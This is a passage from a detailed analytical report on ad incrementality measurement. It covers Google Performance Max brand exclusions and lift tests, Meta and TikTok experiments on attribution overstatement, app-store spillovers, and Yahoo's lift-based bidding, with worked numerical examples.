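### Google's case for automation

Google argues that Performance Max finds customers whom an advertiser's keywords would miss. Citing internal data for October and November 2023, it reports that advertisers outside retail who adopt Performance Max get 27% more conversions or conversion value on average, at a similar cost per acquisition or return on ad spend. If these are ordinary attributed conversions, part of the gain could come from buyers who clicked an ad instead of a free link.

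Google has stronger evidence for search ads in general. In material from its 2025 marketing event, Google reports $6 of extra sales for every dollar advertisers spent on Search, based on 143 lift studies run between January 2021 and July 2024. At that return, an average advertiser would make money if its profit margin before advertising was above about 17%.

But this figure is for Search campaigns, not Performance Max, and it doesn't separate brand searches from others. If half the money returned $12 per dollar and the other half returned nothing, the average would still be $6. Google's *New Performance Max features* (2024) cites a study that Google commissioned from the data company TransUnion. The study used statistical models of sales and spending, and found that Performance Max had a 17% higher ROAS than automated campaigns on social media during the 2023 holiday season. It doesn't address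 brand searches either.

### Keeping brand searches out

Google announced brand exclusions for Performance Max in February 2023. An advertiser picks brands from a list, and the campaign stops bidding on searches that refer to them, including misspellings and names written in other scripts. For example, excluding the browser brand "Chrome" wouldn't block ads on a search for "chrome exhaust tips". Google's *Search targeting & controls for Performance Max* recommends exclusions to advertisers who handle brand searches in a separate campaign, and says exclusions help them avoid paying for clicks from people "already navigating to your site".

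Google's *About brand settings for Search and Performance Max* recommends using these settings only for campaigns that need them and warns that performance may fall. Reported performance can fall even if the advertiser loses no sales.

Suppose a campaign with a target of $20 per conversion spends $10,000 and gets 500 attributed conversions, which meets the target exactly. Of these, 300 come from brand searches at $5 each and 200 from other ads at $42.50 each. If the advertiser excludes searches for its brand name and changes nothing else, the remaining conversions cost more than twice the target, and the bidder will cut back on the other ads. To keep getting all 200 conversions, the advertiser would have to raise the target to $42.50. Whether that is sensible depends on how many of the 200 the ads caused.

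Brand exclusions apply to Google Search, Shopping ads and searches on YouTube, according to Google's *Apply brand exclusions to Performance Max or Search campaigns*. The advertiser can choose to keep its Shopping ads on brand searches. The campaign can still reach existing customers through videos or Gmail. Excluding a brand doesn't prove that the remaining sales are incremental, as the agency Judeluxe points out.

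A separate brand campaign gives brand ads their own budget and target, so their cheap conversions no longer lower the average cost per conversion for the company's other ads. The company still pays for clicks on the brand ads, but it can pause them on their own to see what they add.

Revvim's *What Happens When Performance Max Captures Your Brand Keywords* (2026), a commercial blog post, notes that by May 2026 Google's search-term reports could confirm that Performance Max was buying brand searches, but not what each search cost or whether the sale would have happened anyway. Search Engine Land's *How to think about brand exclusions for Performance Max* suggests considering exclusions if more than half of the traffic or conversions come from brand queries. That threshold is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but a company with aggressive rivals could exceed it and still need the ads.

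An advertiser can also tell Performance Max to bid more for new customers, or to seek only new ones. Google says the second option reduced the cost of acquiring a new customer by 19% on average in its internal studies. Either setting probably brings what the bidder optimizes for closer to what the advertiser wants, since new customers responded most to eBay's ads. But the bidder can still get credit for sales that would have happened anyway, because a new customer may decide to buy from a shop before searching for it by name.

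### What an uplift experiment can miss

Google offers an "uplift experiment" to measure what Performance Max adds to an advertiser's other campaigns. By default, half the traffic can see Performance Max ads and half can't, while the other campaigns continue in both groups. According to its *Experiments FAQs*, Google assigns people to the groups by user account or by cookie, a small file that identifies a browser. It makes the split before targeting and bidding, so the two groups should have equal access to auctions even if ad spending ends up differing between them.

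Google discards the first seven days of data and recommends running the test for at least four to six weeks. It offers no guarantees about the split for people who aren't signed in. If Google identifies someone by cookie, it could put that person's phone and laptop in different groups, which would usually make the measured effect too small.

A more serious problem is that the experiment leaves out purchases made through free links, because Google reports only the conversions from the campaigns in each group. Suppose 100 people in each group search for a shop by name and would buy from it with or without an ad. In the group with Performance Max, 60 of them click its ad. In the other group, the 60 who would have clicked it use the free link instead. The experiment would show 60 extra conversions, although the shop made 100 sales in each group.

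The error would mostly disappear if the shop already had a brand Search campaign and included it in the comparison, because most of the 60 people in the second group would click that campaign's ad and the experiment would count their purchases. So the uplift experiment is better at detecting sales that Performance Max took from the advertiser's other campaigns than sales it took from free links.

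Google doesn't offer these experiments for Performance Max campaigns with a product feed, which many online shops use. Those shops can instead compare Performance Max with a standard Shopping campaign. When a Shopping experiment ends, Google by default applies the change if the results are favorable, which with a target CPA means more conversions at a lower cost per conversion. A campaign could meet this standard by finding new buyers or by getting credit for more people who would have bought anyway.

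Google's Conversion Lift studies suit the question better because they are holdout tests. The control group can be between 1% and 50% of users, and the advertiser has to record every conversion, including those from people who saw no ad. In the example, this kind of study would correctly find no extra sales. Google has cut the minimum budget for a study from about $100,000 to $5,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster*.

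Access for Performance Max is less clear. Google lists it among the supported campaigns in one version of its instructions, but in another tells advertisers to ask their account representative. Google shows results once the "certainty of lift" passes 50%, according to its *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift*. That is a very low threshold for deciding where to spend money. A study of a whole campaign gives one average for brand searches and everything else, so an advertiser would have to test brand searches separately, or compare versions of the campaign with and without them, to learn what they add.

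### Counting brand searches after an ad

In 2025 Google introduced a measure called Branded Searches, which counts how often people search for a brand on Google or YouTube after seeing one of its ads. It could help correct the opposite error, giving an ad too little credit, which happens when a video persuades someone to look up a company and the search ad gets the credit for the sale.

Google's branded searches measure originally covered Performance Max and counted searches for 30 days after a view. By 2026 Google's documentation listed only YouTube and Demand Gen campaigns, with a default window of seven days, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Branded Searches conversion measurement*. The last ad a person viewed gets all the credit for the search, according to Google's *Measuring branded searches (beta)*. If someone who looks up the same shop every week saw one of its video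 ads first, the ad would therefore get credit for their usual search.

Advertisers can see the measure in their reports but can't use it as a bidding goal. Google suggested at launch that this might change, according to Search Engine Land. A bidder that maximized the measure would be rewarded for showing videos to people who were already likely to search for the brand, unless Google also estimated how many of those searches the ads caused.

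## What experiments on Meta found about purchase-optimized ads

Haus's clients changed which searches a Google campaign could buy but not the campaign's goal. On Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, economists changed the goal itself in a test covering more than 70,000 campaigns. When they set Meta's system to look for people likely to click instead of people likely to buy, most campaigns brought in fewer extra customers. This result favors purchase-optimized ads, but other experiments on Meta show that estimates made without randomization often overstate the effect of ads several times over.

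### Activity bias

An advertiser that runs no experiment might compare people who saw its ad with people who could have seen it but didn't. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons these groups differ on Facebook. First, people have to be online to see an ad, so someone on vacation may miss the campaign and also buy nothing online that week. Second, Facebook's delivery system favors people who are likely to do what the advertiser wants. Third, rivals' bids affect who sees the ad. If another company bids heavily for mothers, for example, fewer mothers will see it.

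Lewis, Rao and Reiley named the first of these activity bias in 2011, after an experiment at Yahoo found that an ad increased searches related to the brand by 5.4%. Regressions without the random control group put the increase at 871% to 1,198%, roughly 160 to 220 times the experimental result. This was a hard case for such methods because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, the ad reached 95% of Yahoo's US traffic, so the comparison had to use similar people in other countries.

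Small differences between the groups matter because ads explain very little of what people spend. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, give an example based on typical results from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo. Customers spend $7 each on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. A campaign that costs $0.14 per person raises average spending by 5%, or $0.35. Half of that is profit, so the campaign earns a return of 25%. If equal numbers of people did and didn't see the ad, the share of the variation in spending that the ad explains is

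R² = ¼ · (d/σ)²,

where d is the difference in average spending and σ is the standard deviation. With d at $0.35 and σ at $75, R² is 0.0000054.

Suppose that the people who saw the ad would have spent $1.50 more than people who didn't see it, even without the ad. That difference would explain only 0.01% of the variation in spending, so an analyst could easily overlook it. But it would raise the ad's apparent effect from $0.35 to $1.85, and its apparent return from 25% to about 560%.

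### What 663 experiments showed

In their 2018 paper, Gordon and colleagues tried to adjust for these differences in the 15 experiments mentioned earlier, using Facebook's data on its users, which is far more than most advertisers have. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was still off by a factor of three across all the methods. They also calculated that, for some campaigns, removing the error would have required extra information that explained more than all the data they already had on each user.

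In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise with 663 US experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Facebook had withheld ads from the control groups, much as in a ghost-ads test, which gave a reliable estimate of each ad's effect. The economists then set the control groups aside and tried to reach the same estimates from the test groups alone, by comparing people who had seen the ad with people who hadn't.

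The dataset had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely that person was to convert. Propensity score matching sorted people into 100 bands by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compared those who had and hadn't seen it within each band. Double machine learning used one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would convert, then estimated the ad's effect from what the two models left unexplained.

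The table gives the median lift, where lift is (p1 − p0)/p0 in the earlier notation. Advertisers call early steps, such as viewing a product page, the "upper funnel" and late steps, such as buying, the "lower funnel."

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle funnel, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
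| Lower funnel, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that of every 105 people who converted after seeing the ad, 100 would have converted without it. Crediting the ad with all 105 conversions would overstate its effect 21-fold. Meta may credit the ad with fewer, because some people convert outside its attribution window.

Some of these estimates were too low, so an advertiser couldn't correct them all by dividing by the same number. In one group of lower-funnel results, the median lift was 3.7% in the experiments but −6.9% in the double machine learning estimates, and a quarter of the estimates were below −62%. Both methods were usually more accurate than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, but they seldom improved on it enough to be reliable.

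Errors were larger for remarketing, which targets people who have already dealt with the advertiser, and for campaigns whose control groups converted at a high rate. When many people buy without seeing the ad, there are more purchases that can be mistaken for its effect. The estimates were therefore least reliable where advertisers have the most reason to worry about paying for sales that would have happened anyway.

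The sample covers large campaigns whose advertisers had chosen to run experiments, so smaller advertisers may see different results. Moakler worked at Meta, and the other two economists had worked part-time at Facebook. People in the industry still disagree about how to use the findings. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Karan Dhir, who works on ad measurement at the drug company Genentech, argues that lift figures should count as evidence only if they come from a randomized test.

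These methods judge a campaign afterwards, and Meta's delivery system doesn't use them to pick an audience. When the goal is a purchase, it uses p1 without subtracting p0, as the auto-bidders described earlier do.

### Aiming at purchases or at clicks

Apple made it easier for iPhone users to refuse the tracking that tells Meta about purchases. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues then asked, in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2024), how much worse ads would do if Meta could no longer optimize them for purchases. They assumed advertisers would switch to optimizing for clicks, the closest step to a purchase that Meta can see on its own platform.

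The experiment ran for one week in the fall of 2021, on campaigns that were already under way:

1. Meta set aside 5% of each campaign's audience and 5% of its budget, and kept aiming the ads at likely buyers.
2. It set aside another 5% of each and aimed the same ads at people likely to click.
3. Within each of these two groups, it withheld the ads from a random 10% of people.
4. It counted purchases by everyone, whether or not they had clicked, and compared people who were sent the ads with people from whom it had withheld them.

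This gave two estimates of extra customers per dollar for each campaign, one for each goal, with the same advertiser, ads and week. Meta included advertisers unless they opted out, and 94% of the accounts that saw the notice stayed in. The main analysis covers 70,909 campaigns from more than 160 countries.

Most of these experiments were too small to draw conclusions from individually. In the purchase-optimized group, the median campaign sent ads to about 6,900 people, of whom seven bought, and withheld them from about 770, of whom none did. The economists therefore pooled the results. They treated each result as the campaign's true effect plus random noise, and estimated the distribution of true effects that best fit all the results.

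When ads were optimized for purchases, the median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000, at $38.16 each. Optimizing for clicks instead brought in a median of 6.2 fewer extra customers per $1,000. Subtracting that median loss from the median gain leaves 20 extra customers at $50 each, which matches the published $49.93 apart from rounding. The same budget therefore brings in 24% fewer extra customers, and each costs 31% more.

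The $49.93 is calculated from two medians and is not the median cost among click-optimized campaigns. A campaign with a typical result under purchase optimization wouldn't necessarily have a typical loss. Using averages instead gives a much smaller loss of 7.5 customers out of 105.9, or 7%. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer medians because a few extreme results, some perhaps caused by badly installed tracking tags, strongly affect the averages.

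Other versions of the calculation also show an increase, but its size varies. Before pooling, the raw medians imply a 55% increase, from $23.63 to $36.69. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, put the increase at 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19.

The economists estimate, also from the pooled model, that about 90% of campaigns did better when aimed at purchases than at clicks. In the raw results, more than a quarter did better when aimed at clicks, but the model implies that most of those cases were due to chance.

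Small advertisers lost more customers per dollar than large ones. The median loss was 17.6 customers per $1,000 for advertisers with below-median past spending and 3.8 for the rest. But small advertisers also gained far more customers per dollar to begin with, so their cost per extra customer rose by 28%, compared with 39% for large ones.

Purchase optimization also looked better six months later, when the economists counted purchases again for a week. By the same calculation, an extra customer in that week cost $112.69 with ads aimed at purchases and $154.77 with ads aimed at clicks. The economists had no data for the months in between, so they can't say whether people liked what they had bought or had just seen more ads.

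### How far the result goes

The experiment makes it very unlikely that purchase optimization mainly found people who were about to buy anyway in the typical campaign in the sample. If it had found only such people, it would have produced almost no extra customers, and aiming at clicks could hardly have done worse.

Purchases and clicks are both proxies, so the experiment doesn't show that Meta was buying the right ads. Neither group's ads targeted people whom the ad would persuade, so the experiment didn't measure how many more customers that would have brought in. Wernerfelt and colleagues say of purchase optimization that there is "no guarantee that this method maximizes incremental purchases." They suspect that it did worse in about 10% of campaigns because it found people who were already going to buy, while click optimization reached a wider audience. They didn't test this explanation.

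The paper's purchase counts suggest that most buyers in the purchase-optimized group would have bought without the ads. An average of 76 people per campaign bought after Meta sent them ads, compared with 7 in a holdout group one-ninth the size. Scaling up the 7 gives 63 people who would have bought anyway, so the ads caused about 13 of the 76 purchases. This estimate is rough because the 7 is rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 18, and because a few huge campaigns have a large effect on the averages. Still, crediting the ads with all 76 purchases would overstate their effect about sixfold, even though optimizing for purchases was usually the better choice.

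The economists' choice of sample may have favored purchase optimization. They kept only campaigns with at least three purchases in the purchase-optimized group, because Meta recommends this goal for campaigns that expect at least 50 purchases a week. Some campaigns would have met the three-purchase minimum by luck, which would have improved the results for the purchase-optimized group but not for the click-optimized group. When the economists analyzed all 187,922 campaigns, costs were higher, but they report that switching to click optimization caused a similar percentage loss.

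The experiment had to use a simpler click model than Meta's usual one, which could also have made optimizing for clicks look worse. In a separate test, the simpler model raised the cost per purchase by 10%, but adjusting for this changed the main result little. Losing the data from tracking tags entirely might hurt advertisers more than the experiment found, because the click model could still use that data to make its predictions.

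The experiment missed purchases in physical stores and purchases by people who had refused tracking. It also shows only what would happen if one advertiser switched to optimizing for clicks. If all advertisers switched, ad prices could change or Meta could develop new ways of targeting.

The study by Wernerfelt and colleagues, published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, measured the value of tracking data that benefits Meta's ad business, so Meta had an interest in the result. Wernerfelt and Moakler were Meta employees during the research, and Moakler owned Meta stock. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings. The other two economists, Tuchman and Shapiro, report no financial relationship with Meta.

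### How an inflated measure can still be useful

To spend a fixed budget well, a bidder only has to rank ads correctly. If every ad got four times the credit it deserved, the best ads would still rank highest, and the advertiser could simply read a reported cost of $10 per sale as $40. Problems arise when some ads get far more undeserved credit than others.

In this invented example, an advertiser can spend $100 on ads to one of three groups.

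| Group | Clicks | Attributed purchases | Purchases the ads caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who click on many ads | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Interested shoppers | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Regular customers | 60 | 40 | 1 |

If only the first two groups are available, a bidder that maximizes clicks picks the people who click on many ads and causes two purchases. A bidder that maximizes attributed purchases picks the interested shoppers and causes five. It reports 20, four times as many as it caused, but it is still the better choice. If regular customers are also available, the second bidder picks them instead. It then reports 40 purchases but causes only one, so the advertiser would have done better maximizing clicks.

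Whether the measure points the right way depends on how the baseline varies. Let τ be an ad's true effect, p1 − p0. Since p1 = p0 + τ,

Cov(p1, τ) = Var(τ) + Cov(p0, τ).

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity varies. A high p1 is a sign of an effective ad unless p0 tends to be much lower where ads work well. With purchases per $100 in place of p0 and p1, the covariance is 13.5 for the first two groups in the table and about −7 when the regular customers are added.

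People who search for a brand by name can cause the same problem as the regular customers in this example. Meta's ads appear mostly among posts, where fewer people are about to buy from the advertiser. This may partly explain why purchase optimization did well there, although none of these studies compared ads among posts with ads on brand searches.

Clicks can be useful for the same reason. Lewis and colleagues call measures such as the click rate "enormously useful" for automated targeting, but warn that relying on them too much can lead to very poor spending decisions.

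*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), which analyzes 2,226 Meta experiments, provides the best evidence on how useful attributed conversions are. In the paper's April 2026 version, last-click attribution with a seven-day window has an R² of only 0.19 in predicting extra conversions per dollar. Yet decisions based on it about whether each campaign had met a required level of performance matched those based on the experiment for 80–88% of campaigns.

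A yes-or-no decision is easier to get right than an exact estimate, because even a large error doesn't change the decision if the estimate stays on the right side of the threshold. The agreement would also be less impressive if most campaigns were clear successes, since approving all of them would then be right most of the time.

Past experiments can make last-click figures more useful. In the simplest version of the economists' method, a model learns from those experiments to predict the control group's purchase rate from the test group's. For a new campaign with no control group, it predicts what that group's rate would have been and subtracts it from the campaign's actual rate to estimate the ad's effect. The full model predicts the effect directly from many features of the campaign, including its last-click conversions. It has an R² of 0.88, and its predictions lead to different decisions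 than the experiments in 8–12% of cases. Meta's incremental attribution setting uses similar methods.

This approach needs many experiments, and they have to resemble the campaigns whose effects it will predict. When the model was trained on only 50 experiments, its R² was 0.37. With the full data, its R² was 0.72 for advertisers that weren't in its training data. R² fell by about 21 percentage points when the model predicted results for a year missing from its training data. Gordon and colleagues assume that the relationship between a campaign's features and its effect stays stable. A bidder that maximized the model's predictions could change that relationship by favoring ads whose effects the model overestimates.

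## TikTok's measured gap between credited and extra new users

TikTok sells ads, but it also buys them to attract new users to its own app. In June 2026, TikTok staff published results in which attribution credited these ads with roughly three to four times as many new users as experiments showed they had added. The staff built a correction that learns from experiments, much as Gordon and colleagues' model does for campaigns on Meta, and TikTok began using the corrected figures to decide where to spend.

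### How many credited users were extra

In this study, "lift" means the number of new users the ads added, not a percentage increase as it did for Meta. The cannibalization rate is

C = 1 − Lift/Attributed.

The study reports how far attribution overstated the lift. Call this overstatement e, which is (Attributed − Lift)/Lift. Attributed users are then (1 + e) times the lift, so

C = e/(1 + e).

An overstatement of 100% therefore means that half of the credited users were not incremental, and an overstatement of 900% means that 90% were not. The table converts the eight published results in this way. They come from two rounds of experiments on two channels in each of two markets.

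| Market and channel | Overstatement, rounds 1 and 2 | Cannibalization rate, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market A, channel 1 | 214%, 179% | 68%, 64% |
| Market A, channel 2 | 200%, 225% | 67%, 69% |
| Market B, channel 1 | 214%, 224% | 68%, 69% |
| Market B, channel 2 | 334%, 259% | 77%, 72% |

Of every 1,000 new users credited to these ads, only about 230 to 358 were extra. The staff picked these eight results as representative examples and withheld the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. The range of 64% to 77% covers only two unnamed markets. The results also lack margins of error, and an experiment that underestimated lift by chance would make the overstatement look larger.

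The gap is much wider than on Meta, where Gordon and colleagues found that last-click attribution overstated extra conversions per dollar by a factor of 1.33 on average and 2.0 for travel companies. Those factors mean cannibalization rates of about 25% and 50%. TikTok's fame may be part of the reason. As with eBay, many people who saw its ads already knew about it and may have been about to install the app. Differences between the attribution rules could also matter.

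### Correcting the count with experiments

TikTok needs figures every day to manage its budgets, but it can run only occasional experiments. The correction fills the gaps in three steps:

1. Experiments fix the scale. Each one compares lift with attributed users and gives a cannibalization rate for one channel over one period.
2. A model extends those rates to other days, using daily data that tend to move with cannibalization. This gives each channel a daily estimate of how many credited users would have come anyway.
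3. The system divides that number among smaller units, such as campaigns, so that the parts add up to the channel's total.

Suppose an experiment shows that 300 of a channel's 1,000 credited users were extra, a cannibalization rate of 70%. On a later day, the channel is credited with 1,200 users, and the model estimates a rate of 72%. The system subtracts 864 users from the channel's total, leaving 336, and divides that deduction among the channel's campaigns.

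The second step works only while the relationship between the daily data and cannibalization stays the same. A product launch, a change of season or a shift between channels could change that relationship, and TikTok would then need new experiments. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a platform could run small experiments continuously in the background to keep such a model current.

Experiments can also bias the model if an ad only speeds up an installation. Someone who would have joined TikTok next month but joins today because of an ad counts as an extra user in a short test. Over a longer period, the ad added nobody, so the true cannibalization rate is higher than the measured one.

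Amazon uses a related method for the ads it sells. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) begins with a single correction factor. If last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 conversions and an experiment shows that it caused 900, the factor is 0.9, and Amazon could apply it to similar campaigns that it hasn't tested.

Amazon's full system combines several attribution models, with weights chosen to predict the results of experiments, of which it has hundreds of thousands. In a simple example, a shopper sees an ad for a brand, then an ad for one of its products, and buys. Last-touch attribution, with a weight of 0.6, gives the product ad all the credit. A machine learning model, with a weight of 0.4, gives it 0.7 of the credit. The product ad's combined credit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the brand ad gets the other 0.12.

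The weights in this example add up to 1, so ads still get credit for the whole sale. Weights fitted to experiments could add up to less, but Amazon turns the credits into shares for advertisers. If two campaigns caused $2,000 and $6,000 of sales, their shares would be 25% and 75%, the same as if they had caused $200 and $600. The shares can help an advertiser choose between campaigns, but an advertiser can't tell from them how many sales would have happened anyway, which TikTok's correction estimates. Amazon also uses the credits to train the models that optimize its ads.

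### Testing the correction

TikTok's staff checked their method against 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, using earlier data to predict later results. They also tested a machine learning model that uses each device's records to estimate how likely its owner was to install TikTok without an ad. This estimate is meant to be something like p0 for each person, but it isn't calibrated to experiments.

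| Method | Reduction in error compared with attribution | Median error | Range of the middle half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model | 69% | −4.8% | −38% to 44% |
| Experiment-calibrated correction | 91% | 0.6% | −8% to 7% |

The device model's errors largely canceled out, but it was often badly wrong about individual channels. In the first round for channel 2 in market B, about 230 of every 1,000 credited users were extra. The calibrated correction would have estimated about 247, and the device model about 85.

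The eight published results probably overstate the calibrated correction's advantage over the device model. Across all the experiments, the device model's error was about 3.6 times the correction's. In the eight examples, by a simple average, it was about ten times the correction's. Some of this difference could come from weighting, because the overall figures give more weight to experiments with more lift.

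The experiments can't check the third step, because dividing a channel's total among campaigns leaves the total unchanged. The staff instead looked at the effects of a policy change in one advertising channel. With the third step, most of the change in corrected users appeared in that channel, while without it, unrelated channels seemed to change too. This makes the division more plausible but doesn't measure any campaign's effect, and the staff warn against reading the campaign figures as measured effects.

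### Moving the budgets

TikTok sends the corrected figures to the parts of its business that calculate returns, divide budgets, diagnose channel problems and evaluate campaigns. Teams then changed their budgets and strategy for buying traffic. Afterwards, the measured cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points.

The correction matters most for budgets when attribution overstates some channels more than others. In the first round, it overstated both channels in market A by about the same factor, but in market B the factors were 3.14 for channel 1 and 4.34 for channel 2. Each user credited to channel 2 in market B therefore represented only 72% as many extra new users as one credited to channel 1, and a team comparing the cost per credited user would have put too much money into channel 2.

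Better figures plausibly led to better budgets, but the 15-point fall is only suggestive because the study describes no control group of markets that kept using the old figures. The rate could have fallen for other reasons. For instance, if fewer people were installing TikTok on their own, fewer such installs would have been credited to ads, even with no change in budgets. Teams may also have acted when the rate was unusually high and likely to fall anyway. A stronger test would have given the corrected figures to a random half of the markets first.

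The "after" rate could be too low if TikTok estimated it with the correction model instead of new experiments, because teams will tend to favor channels whose rates the model has underestimated.

A lower cannibalization rate also doesn't guarantee more new users for the money. In an invented example, a company spends $500 on a cheap channel and $2,000 on an expensive one.

| | Cheap channel | Expensive channel |
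|---|---|---|
| Credited users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra users | 200 | 500 |
| Cannibalization rate | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per credited user | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost per extra user | $2.50 | $4.00 |

The overall cannibalization rate is 65%. If the company drops the cheap channel, the rate falls to 50%, but the company loses 200 extra users. Spending the $500 on the expensive channel would bring back only 125 of them at the same price. TikTok's teams could avoid this mistake because TikTok also uses the corrected figures to calculate return on investment, which takes cost into account. The study doesn't report how many extra users TikTok gained or what they cost.

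The study describes decisions about budgets and traffic strategy. Bidding software may also have steered the ads towards people who were about to install TikTok, but the study doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the teams that set the budgets. Its results reflect a whole system of people and software that had been working from a faulty measure, so they can't show what a bidding algorithm learned to do.

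### Ads that bring in unpaid installs

Attribution can also give ads too little credit. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, studied a large US mobile game developer they call GameSpace. The company advertised through more than 85 publishers and used last-touch attribution to separate paid installs from "organic" ones, which were not credited to an ad. The data cover 500 days for six games, each on Android and iPhone.

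GameSpace stopped advertising all six games from day 75 to day 98, and organic installs fell by about 27%, with estimates ranging from 20% to 30%. If the ads had mostly taken credit for people who were coming anyway, organic installs should have risen, as clicks on eBay's free links did.

All the games lost their ads at once, so the study had no unaffected games to compare them with, and something else could have reduced installs in those weeks. GameSpace had also spent some of its ad budget early, so the study compares no ads with unusually heavy advertising. An earlier version of the study partly addresses both problems by looking at two games that lost their ads at other times while the rest kept theirs. It estimated a 24% fall in organic installs.

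Ju and colleagues also studied ordinary changes in daily spending. Each $100 of spending was associated with 32.3 paid installs and 2.2 organic ones, or about 7 organic installs for every 100 paid. In the notation used for TikTok, that is a cannibalization rate of about −7%. But the organic estimate was far from statistically significant (p = 0.51), so the shutoff is better evidence of a spillover.

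The shutoff also implies a larger effect. In the earlier version, organic installs are about 40% of the total, so losing 27% of them would mean losing about 18 for every 100 paid installs. The heavy spending before the shutoff may explain some of the difference between 7 and 18.

The economists' explanation is that ads push a game up the app store's charts, where more people find it. When the ads stopped, the games' rank numbers roughly tripled, as if a game had fallen from 50th place to about 163rd. An extra $1,000 of spending was associated with a rank about 4.5% better the next day. Accounting for rank shrank the association between spending and organic installs by 65%, or by 32% when the economists included days on which a game had dropped off the chart. This shrinkage only weakly supports the explanation, because the original association was so uncertain.

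Ju and colleagues point out that a randomized holdout test can miss this kind of spillover because everyone sees the same chart. Suppose 100 people in each group would install a game if it weren't advertised. The ads persuade another 300 people in the treatment group, and the game's higher rank brings in 20 more in each group. Comparing 420 installs with 120 gives a lift of 300, but the campaign caused 340 installs across the two groups.

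If TikTok's experiments also divided individual people rather than whole markets, they may have overstated cannibalization. TikTok's correction doesn't fully model such spillovers. However, the games were much less familiar than TikTok, and Ju and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity is why their result differs so much from eBay's.

Even a spillover as large as GameSpace's would not close TikTok's gap. Adding 7 extra users for every 100 credited would lower the published cannibalization rates from 64–77% to about 57–70%, and adding 18 would lower them to about 46–59%. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because people who would have installed TikTok anyway don't improve its chart ranking.

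## Bidders that aim at sales caused by the ad

TikTok corrected the figures its teams use to set budgets, but a more direct remedy is to make the bidding software itself aim for sales the ads would cause. Researchers at Yahoo tried this in live auctions. All five of their advertisers got more conversions for the same money, but the company buying the ads had to pay more for the ads. Two researchers at Netflix designed a more rigorous version but published only simulations. Meta has offered a setting of this kind worldwide since June 2025, and outside experiments from 2026 lean in its favor. All three rely on a model's estimate of how much an ad changes behavior, so a bidder can still waste money on people whose response the model overestimates.

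### Yahoo's lift-based bidder

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, by Xu, Shao and colleagues, covers demand-side platforms, companies that buy ads on behalf of advertisers. In the paper's setting, the advertiser pays the platform a fixed amount for each attributed conversion, and the platform pays for the ads. The platform usually bids that amount times p1, the probability that the user converts if shown the ad. Lift-based bidding replaces p1 with p1 − p0, where p0 is the probability that the user converts without seeing the ad, and uses a larger multiplier.

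In the paper's example, the advertiser pays $100 per attributed conversion. User A converts with probability 0.04 after seeing the ad and 0.03 without it. For user B, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. The highest rival bid for each user is $3.50.

| | Bidding on p1 | Bidding on p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for user A | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Bid for user B | $2.00 | $3.80 |
| Who sees the ad | A | B |
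| Expected conversions, both users | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| What the platform pays for the ad | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| What the platform expects to earn | $4.00 | $2.00 |

With lift-based bidding, the advertiser gets 22% more conversions and pays half as much. The platform's expected profit of $0.50 becomes a loss of $1.50.

The lift-based bids use a multiplier of $200 because at $100 the platform would seldom win against rivals that bid on p1. Xu and colleagues scale the multiplier up by the ratio of average p1 to average lift, which is about two for these users.

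To estimate lift, they trained one model on users, including those who had seen none of the advertiser's ads. Its inputs included how often and how recently each person had seen those ads. For each chance to show an ad, they ran the model with and without one more ad in the person's history and took the difference between the two predictions. However, the ads in the training data had not been shown at random, so the estimated lift could include purchases that people already intended to make.

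In the live test, Xu and colleagues randomly split users into three equal groups, one with no ads, one with a bidder that used p1, and one with the lift-based bidder. Each advertiser's campaign ran for a week, and the two bidders had equal budgets. The researchers counted conversions for three weeks from the start of the campaign.

| Advertiser | Conversions with no ads | Extra conversions, p1 bidder | Extra conversions, lift-based bidder | Added cost of ads for the lift-based bidder |
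|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 823 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,892 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5,610 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

In total, the lift-based bidder brought in 3,672 extra conversions and the other bidder 1,406, so it did about 2.6 times as well.

The results for some advertisers are weak. If conversions were independent events, chance would typically move the difference between two groups by the square root of their combined count. For advertiser 3, the lift-based group had 32 more conversions than the p1 group, but chance could easily produce a gap of 55. Advertiser 2's result is borderline, with a gap of 84 where chance would typically produce 43. The gaps for the other three advertisers are too large to be explained by chance on this assumption. The real noise was probably greater, because the researchers counted signals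 from a tracking tag, which one person can trigger several times.

### More sales for the same credit

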